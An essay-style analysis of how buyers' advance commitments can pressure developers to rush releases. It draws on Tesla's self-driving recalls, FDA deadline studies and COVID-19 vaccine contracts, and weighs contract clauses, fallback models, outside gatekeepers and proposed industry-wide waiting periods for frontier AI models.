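That second recall is the closest Tesla came to showing that a broad release had been premature. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened another a year later, after reports of cars running red lights and driving into opposing lanes. The package also put pedestrians and other drivers at risk, though they had not bought it.

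### Old computers and new lawsuits

A software update can't give many owners what they paid for, because Hardware 3, the computer Tesla began installing in their cars in 2019, isn't powerful enough. In January 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would have to replace it for owners who had bought the package. In November 2026, two law firms in Austria were preparing to sue Tesla on behalf of buyers who had paid several thousand euros (News.at, *Österreichische Anwälte wollen Tesla klagen*, 2026). The next month Musk admitted for the first time that Hardware 3 had a fault, which affected about four million cars (Wietlisbach, *Musk gibt Chip-Defekt bei vier Millionen Teslas zu*, 2026).

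These buyers have little leverage. They can buy a different car next time, but Tesla already has their money for this one. Suing alone over a few thousand dollars is rarely worthwhile, so their leverage depends largely on whether courts let them sue as a group. A federal judge in San Francisco allowed two groups of California buyers to do so in August 2025, partly because Tesla had not demonstrated a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its cars. The court had already sent other owners to private arbitration because their contracts required it.

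In October 2026 an appeals court threw out the judge's order, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The owners have asked a larger panel of the court to reconsider, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports. Another group had filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in June, also citing Tesla's early claims about its hardware. If owners can't sue together, delivering self-driving late will cost Tesla much less.

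### Whether prepaid buyers hurried Tesla

Tesla's accounts are the best evidence that prepaid buyers could have affected a release date. When a company sells something it hasn't delivered, it can't count all of the payment as revenue yet. According to its 2022 annual report, Tesla recognized $324 million of this deferred revenue when it opened the software to all North American buyers that November. Tesla could therefore improve its results for the quarter by releasing software to people who had already paid.

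However, the sum was only about 1.3% of that quarter's revenue and brought in no new cash. Musk had publicly promised a wide release by the end of the year, and Tesla's share price was falling sharply. More drivers would also give Tesla more data for improving the software. Any of these could explain the release date without pressure from buyers. The owners' lawsuits are about misleading claims and money, not about getting the software sooner.

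Tesla also didn't put prepaid buyers first when it began to offer rides without a human driver. In June 2025 it started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, using its own cars with an employee in each, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides without an employee on board. Tesla could control this service more easily than a release to private owners because it chose the cars and the streets. The service also brought in new revenue from each ride, while people who had bought the package in 2016 would pay nothing more when it worked.

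So prepayment may have made Tesla less hurried, at least about full self-driving. A customer who has paid in full can no longer make the threat that Walgreens made. Most AI customers, including the insurer, still can, because they pay for a new model only when they use it. Tesla customers who subscribe to the package monthly, an option since 2021, are in a similar position.

### Why bets on faster chips were mostly harmless

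For decades, computer makers and software companies also planned around products that didn't exist yet. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore had predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years, and these companies designed products for the faster chips they expected. This put chipmakers under heavy pressure, and one that fell behind could lose major customers. In 2020, after years of delays at Intel, Apple announced that it would replace the Intel processors in its Macs with its own. But a chip that arrived early or late rarely endangered anyone, and even a faulty one mostly cost its maker money. After users discovered in 1994 that Intel's Pentium processor made occasional errors in division, the company took a charge of $475 million.

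Advance commitments do harm only where releasing a product earlier makes it less safe, and for most of the chip industry's history, release timing had little to do with safety. The exceptions include Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of security flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018. The flaws came from the way processors work ahead to save time. Attackers could use them to read passwords and other private data, and some of the fixes made computers slower.

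## What keeps a safety gate firm when buyers have already committed

A medicine that reaches the market too early can kill people, so a regulator decides when its maker may start selling it. In the United States, that regulator is the FDA, and researchers have measured what happened when it had to decide on new drugs by a deadline. In 2020, the FDA made COVID-19 vaccine makers wait for more safety data, even though governments had already bought the doses.

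### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The FDA used to take years to review many new drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees so the agency could hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on most applications within a set time, usually between six months and a year. It can refuse a drug, or ask for more evidence, and still meet its deadline.

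Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered in the weeks before these deadlines. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons compared with drugs it approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Companies rarely withdraw drugs, so the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

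The FDA disputed the finding. Citeline's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal when the study came out in March. That July, the New England Journal of Medicine published a letter in which FDA staff pointed to errors in the data and said their own analysis did not support the link. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by their conclusion. The ratios above predate that correction, so their exact size is less reliable than their direction.

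In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the others' rate of later safety events.

Careful reviewers could have produced the same results. A drug with worrying side effects takes longer to discuss, so its review is more likely to be unfinished when the deadline approaches. Those side effects also make the drug more likely to cause safety problems after approval. Downing and colleagues found fewer safety events among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days, which fits this explanation, since easy cases go through quickly.

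*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that patients later report more serious harm from these drugs. This pattern is hard to explain by the difficulty of the drugs alone, because a difficult drug has no particular reason to be ready just before Christmas. Reviewers might still leave the hardest files until last, but haste probably causes at least part of the effect.

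### Vaccines that governments bought before the trials ended

In July 2020, before the main trial had started, the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine. The government would pay on delivery, and only after the FDA had authorized or approved the vaccine. In August it promised Moderna up to $1.525 billion for another 100 million doses, including extra payments for timely delivery. It also paid several companies to start production before their trials ended, knowing it might have to throw the doses away.

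The buyers had therefore committed a great deal, and one of the contracts rewarded speed. President Donald Trump also wanted a vaccine before the November 3 election.

On September 8, the chief executives of nine companies pledged to apply for authorization only after a large final-stage trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. On October 6, the FDA published guidance that required half of the people in such a trial to have been followed for at least two months after their last dose. The White House had held it up for about two weeks, and Trump called it a "political hit job". Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, then said the company would not apply before the third week of November. It applied on November 20, and the FDA authorized the vaccine on December 11.

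The rule caused less delay than this sequence suggests. Pfizer announced on November 9 that the vaccine worked, only 11 days before applying for permission. More than a thousand Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 then, so even 11 days mattered. But the factories kept making doses during the wait, which gave Pfizer more to deliver when permission came.

The contract also paid Pfizer only if its vaccine was authorized, a decision Pfizer didn't control. Walgreens had tied its payment to a launch date, which Theranos could meet by opening before its device worked.

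Another reason was that a rushed vaccine would have been much less useful to the government. Nobody had to take it, and the Pew Research Center found in September that the share of Americans who said they would probably or definitely get vaccinated had fallen from 72% in May to 51%. By waiting for safety data, the companies protected their market. They had less to fear from lawsuits, because federal law shielded them from nearly all claims about the vaccines. They waited even though, in the terms of the earlier testing model, the legal part of their loss from a bad release was small.

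An outside regulator was not enough by itself to keep the gate firm. In March 2020 the FDA authorized emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had praised, then revoked the authorization in June. Russia approved its own vaccine in August, before the final-stage trial. The FDA's vaccine rule was harder to weaken because the agency published its requirement of two months of follow-up before anyone knew the results. Marion Gruber and Philip Krause, who ran the FDA's vaccine office, explained that harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so anyone who wanted a shorter period had to dispute that reason in public.

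The government had also bought from several companies, so the FDA could refuse one product without leaving the buyer with nothing. The government promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion for a vaccine that never got US authorization, but Americans had other vaccines.

### Contracts that excuse a delay for safety

An AI customer could make an agreement like the US government's with Pfizer, paying for a future model only once it has passed its safety gate. The customer could also agree not to claim compensation if the developer postpones the release for safety reasons. This would remove compensation for safety delays from the developer's weekly cost of delay. In the earlier example with 100 compensated customers, it would raise the best testing time from 7.6 weeks back to 16.1.

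The insurer that has closed its claims office would want something in return for giving up compensation for safety delays. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a six-week delay, giving up that compensation costs it about $0.4 million on average. A developer could offer a discount of that size. Both might do better if the developer instead agreed to pay compensation only if the model has to be withdrawn, which the insurer also fears.

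The wording of such a clause could make it fail, because a developer that is late for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of computers, has a strong incentive to say it is being careful. The contract could require an outside evaluator to confirm the reason, but the evaluator would then need access to an unreleased model. The clause also doesn't stop a customer from accepting the delay and then giving its next project to a rival. This lost business can make up most of the cost of delay, and no contract term about compensation addresses it.

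Making payment depend on passing the gate also has a weakness, because a developer that runs the gate can collect the money by letting the model through. The condition protects people only if someone else decides whether the developer has met it.

### Release dates

The drug studies give developers a reason not to promise dates. If a developer has told customers that a model will arrive in March, safety staff who have doubts in late February are in the same position as an FDA reviewer with an unfinished file near a deadline. Without a promised date, fewer customers leave in anger over a delay, and none can seek compensation for a missed contract date. Fewer may also close an office in advance, since they can't tell when the model would be available.

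A developer could instead announce when it will decide whether to release a model. The FDA's deadlines are also for decisions, and approvals still bunched around them, so this would help only if buyers believed the developer might say no. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 a few weeks before its planned launch makes a refusal more believable than it used to be.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next generation of models. The company said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Customers can plan around a statement like this, but they can't fairly complain if the start moves to March, because Anthropic warned them that the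 delay might grow.

Withholding a release date also has drawbacks. A customer with no official date will guess from the intervals between past releases or rely on a salesperson's hint, and may make a riskier commitment than if the developer had told it the truth. The largest customers would probably get the best hints. If a rival announces a date, the silent developer's customers may switch to the rival. Developers that tell businesses to prepare for a tenfold improvement within the year have already given them a vague deadline.

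### Fallback models

A customer that can keep working with an older model has less reason to leave when the new one is late. When the government had Fable 5 suspended in June, customers could return to Opus 4.8. A developer could make this fallback dependable by promising to support each model for several years, and by letting customers use people or another supplier for tasks the old model fails.

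This measure affects how many customers leave. The table uses the developer described earlier, which loses $20 million in sales for each week of delay and $3.2 million for each large customer that leaves.

| Large customers leaving each week | Weekly cost of delay | Best testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $340 million | None |
| 25 | $100 million | None |
| 10 | $52 million | 6.5 weeks |
| 1 | $23.2 million | 14.6 weeks |
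| 0 | $20 million | 16.1 weeks |

This developer would have to keep more than three-quarters of the departing customers before even a short test was worth the money, so keeping half would not change its testing. A modest improvement in old models might therefore have no visible effect on safety, while a large one could make testing worthwhile.

Fallbacks also have limits. Continued support for the old model lets the insurer keep processing simple claims, but it doesn't reduce the backlog of disputes.

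One problem is that a fallback reduces the damage from a bad release as well as from a late one, because customers can switch back if the developer has to withdraw the new model. If it halves both the harm from delay and the developer's expected loss from an untested release, the best testing time stays the same. A fallback doesn't help people outside the company, such as patients at a hospital that attackers target. A developer that keeps many old models running also has to maintain them and keep their safeguards up to date.

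### Restructuring in stages

Governments that bought vaccines early risked their money, but they kept everything they would need if the vaccines failed, including open hospitals and testing for the virus. The insurer took a greater risk by dismissing the people who did the work.

The insurer could close half the office first. In the earlier example, where restructuring takes a year, closing the whole office at once gained $0.8 million on average but lost $16 million if the model never came. If costs and gains are proportional to the size of the closure, closing half would gain $0.4 million on average and lose $8 million at worst. The insurer could close the other half once the model exists, and would roughly break even on it. It would therefore give up $0.4 million of expected profit to halve its worst loss, and a year's delay would cost it $7 million instead of $14 million.

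That precaution is easy to take, and Meta took a version of it when it split its layoffs into two waves. The second stage should depend on a test of the released model on real work. If the insurer sets a fixed date for it instead, it is again betting that the model will be ready on time.

For the developer, staging mainly makes customers less likely to leave during a delay. The developer may also lose fewer sales, because fewer disputes are waiting for the new model. But it can't make customers stage their restructuring. A company's lease may not allow it to close half an office, and a company that fears its rivals may think half a restructuring leaves it behind. The developer can help by letting customers try a new model on old cases before they dismiss anyone. Doing so before the model has passed its tests, though, creates a group of companies that have seen what the model can do and want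 it at once.

### Outside control of the gate

Unlike the measures discussed so far, an outside gatekeeper takes the release decision away from the company that loses money from a delay. The developer still loses that money, but the loss matters less because it can't release the model without the gatekeeper's approval.

According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a US executive order from the spring of 2026 rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting" for AI models. The government did stop Fable 5 in June, but the essay argues that a dependable brake must work before release and follow a rule the developer knew in advance, and the June order did neither. The essay reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained oversight of existing models but no authority over whether to train the next one. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the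 employees vote with them.

A November 2026 plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would change the law to let the government block both the sale of a model and its use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some independent evaluators.

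Embedded evaluators could correct one fault in the Boeing case, where the regulator based its decision on information that Boeing controlled. But they might depend on the company's goodwill, as outside testers do now. A legal right of access would make them less dependent on it.

Even an independent safety reviewer can rush a decision. Pfizer could not fire the FDA, but the agency depends on company fees and has to meet deadlines. For many decisions, the FDA also asks a committee of outside experts to vote in public, a protection that AI regulators could copy. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier studies, reports that the agency usually follows these votes, and that when it departs from them, it is usually to be more cautious. Before the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine, its advisers voted 17 to 4 in favor. The main scientific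 judgment was therefore already on record when newspapers reported the next day that the White House had threatened to dismiss the agency's head unless he acted by evening, an account he disputed.

The two-month rule is the harder part to copy. Vaccine scientists knew roughly when side effects appear, but nobody knows how long an AI model must be in use before its dangerous abilities come to light. A trial among vetted partners might never reveal them, because those partners are the people least likely to misuse the model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, expects disputed judgment calls however a government designs the process. He supports the blocking power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

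Courts can act as a weaker gate after a model is released. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. The developer would then still risk having to pay for a bad release. The vaccine makers were protected from such lawsuits, which suggests that liability matters less when a strict gate is already in place.

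### A wait that binds every developer

The most direct way to keep customers from leaving a developer that delays a release is to make its rivals wait too.

Many of the people who build these models have asked for a way to slow down together. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on July 28 that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter later had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a joint slowdown, but it doesn't ask for a slowdown now or set a waiting time.

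Amodei's November plan would keep a safety gate firm by requiring a waiting period, even when buyers have already committed. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a developer could not use that model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The proposed wait, as Lifland quotes it, restricts research but not sales. A developer could sell the new model to the insurer on the first day, as long as the model had passed any other checks. Sales would be among the most valuable uses left for the model during those weeks, so the rule might even strengthen the case for an early release. The rule would protect testing time indirectly, because each developer's next model would arrive later and its rivals' customers would have less reason to switch. To protect testing time directly, the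 wait would have to cover release as well. Amodei's blocking power and mandatory tests come closer to that. So does a proposal from OpenAI co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

Several critics think the wait is too short to do much. In Lifland's model of AI progress, a 60-to-90-day wait delays AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a similar model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. These delays are small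 because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Amodei has offered to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to about 85.

By the same estimates, the insurer seems able to afford the wait. If the model it needs arrived five months late, it would lose about $5.8 million at the earlier rate of $14 million a year. That estimate is probably too high, because a model should need less capability to settle insurance disputes than to do nearly all office work. The insurer would also be no worse off than its competitors, who would be waiting for the same models.

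David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape a law to keep competitors out. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially those that sell a single family of models, and can't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

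He has a point about audits and risk assessments, which cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. A law that covered every model an insurer adapts for its own claims would be far too expensive, and might push customers toward the largest developers and lock them in. But the proposed wait applies to frontier models much more capable than existing ones, and few startups train those. How many startups the wait would affect depends on where lawmakers set the capability threshold. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about exempting small models, since anyone who can download one may be able to remove its safeguards.

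Sacks doesn't make a related charge, that the largest companies would gain from a common wait even if it made nobody safer. The wait would save the developer in the example $320 million a week that it would otherwise lose to departing customers. That saving also makes longer testing affordable, so the companies' self-interest isn't evidence against the rule, but it is a reason to let someone else write the details. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

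A shared delay also has to cover the suppliers that customers could switch to. If it bound only American developers, some customers could move to a Chinese model such as Kimi K3, though many banks and hospitals could not. Amodei's September plan leaves agreement with China to its third step. The second step, coordination among companies in democracies, needs the government's help because some forms of it would be legally difficult. VandeHei and Allen wrote on December 2 that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei published the plan.

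Neither the letter nor Amodei's plan deals with customers' commitments. The letter describes pressure from rival companies and countries. Amodei warned in September that commercial incentives can drive a "race to the bottom", but none of his five principles for legislation concerns sales contracts, promised dates or what developers tell businesses to expect. In November he described customers as a good influence, saying that when they choose a developer because of a responsible practice, its rivals become more interested in that practice.

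If the law set a minimum wait of 60 days, every customer would know the earliest date work on the next model could speed up. If the wait also covered release, they would know the earliest day they could buy. Sales teams would plan around day 61. The FDA's experience suggests that approvals would then cluster on that day, and that some of the models would not be ready. A minimum wait would need to be followed by a separate test with no deadline for passing.

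Anthropic is already trying something like this on its own. Constantin reports that it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and that some launches have slipped as a result. Because the pause has no set end date, customers who have bet on those models don't know how long they will wait. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, wrote that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what a long delay would cost, and the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before. Still, Anthropic told its new shareholders about the delay less than two weeks after going public.
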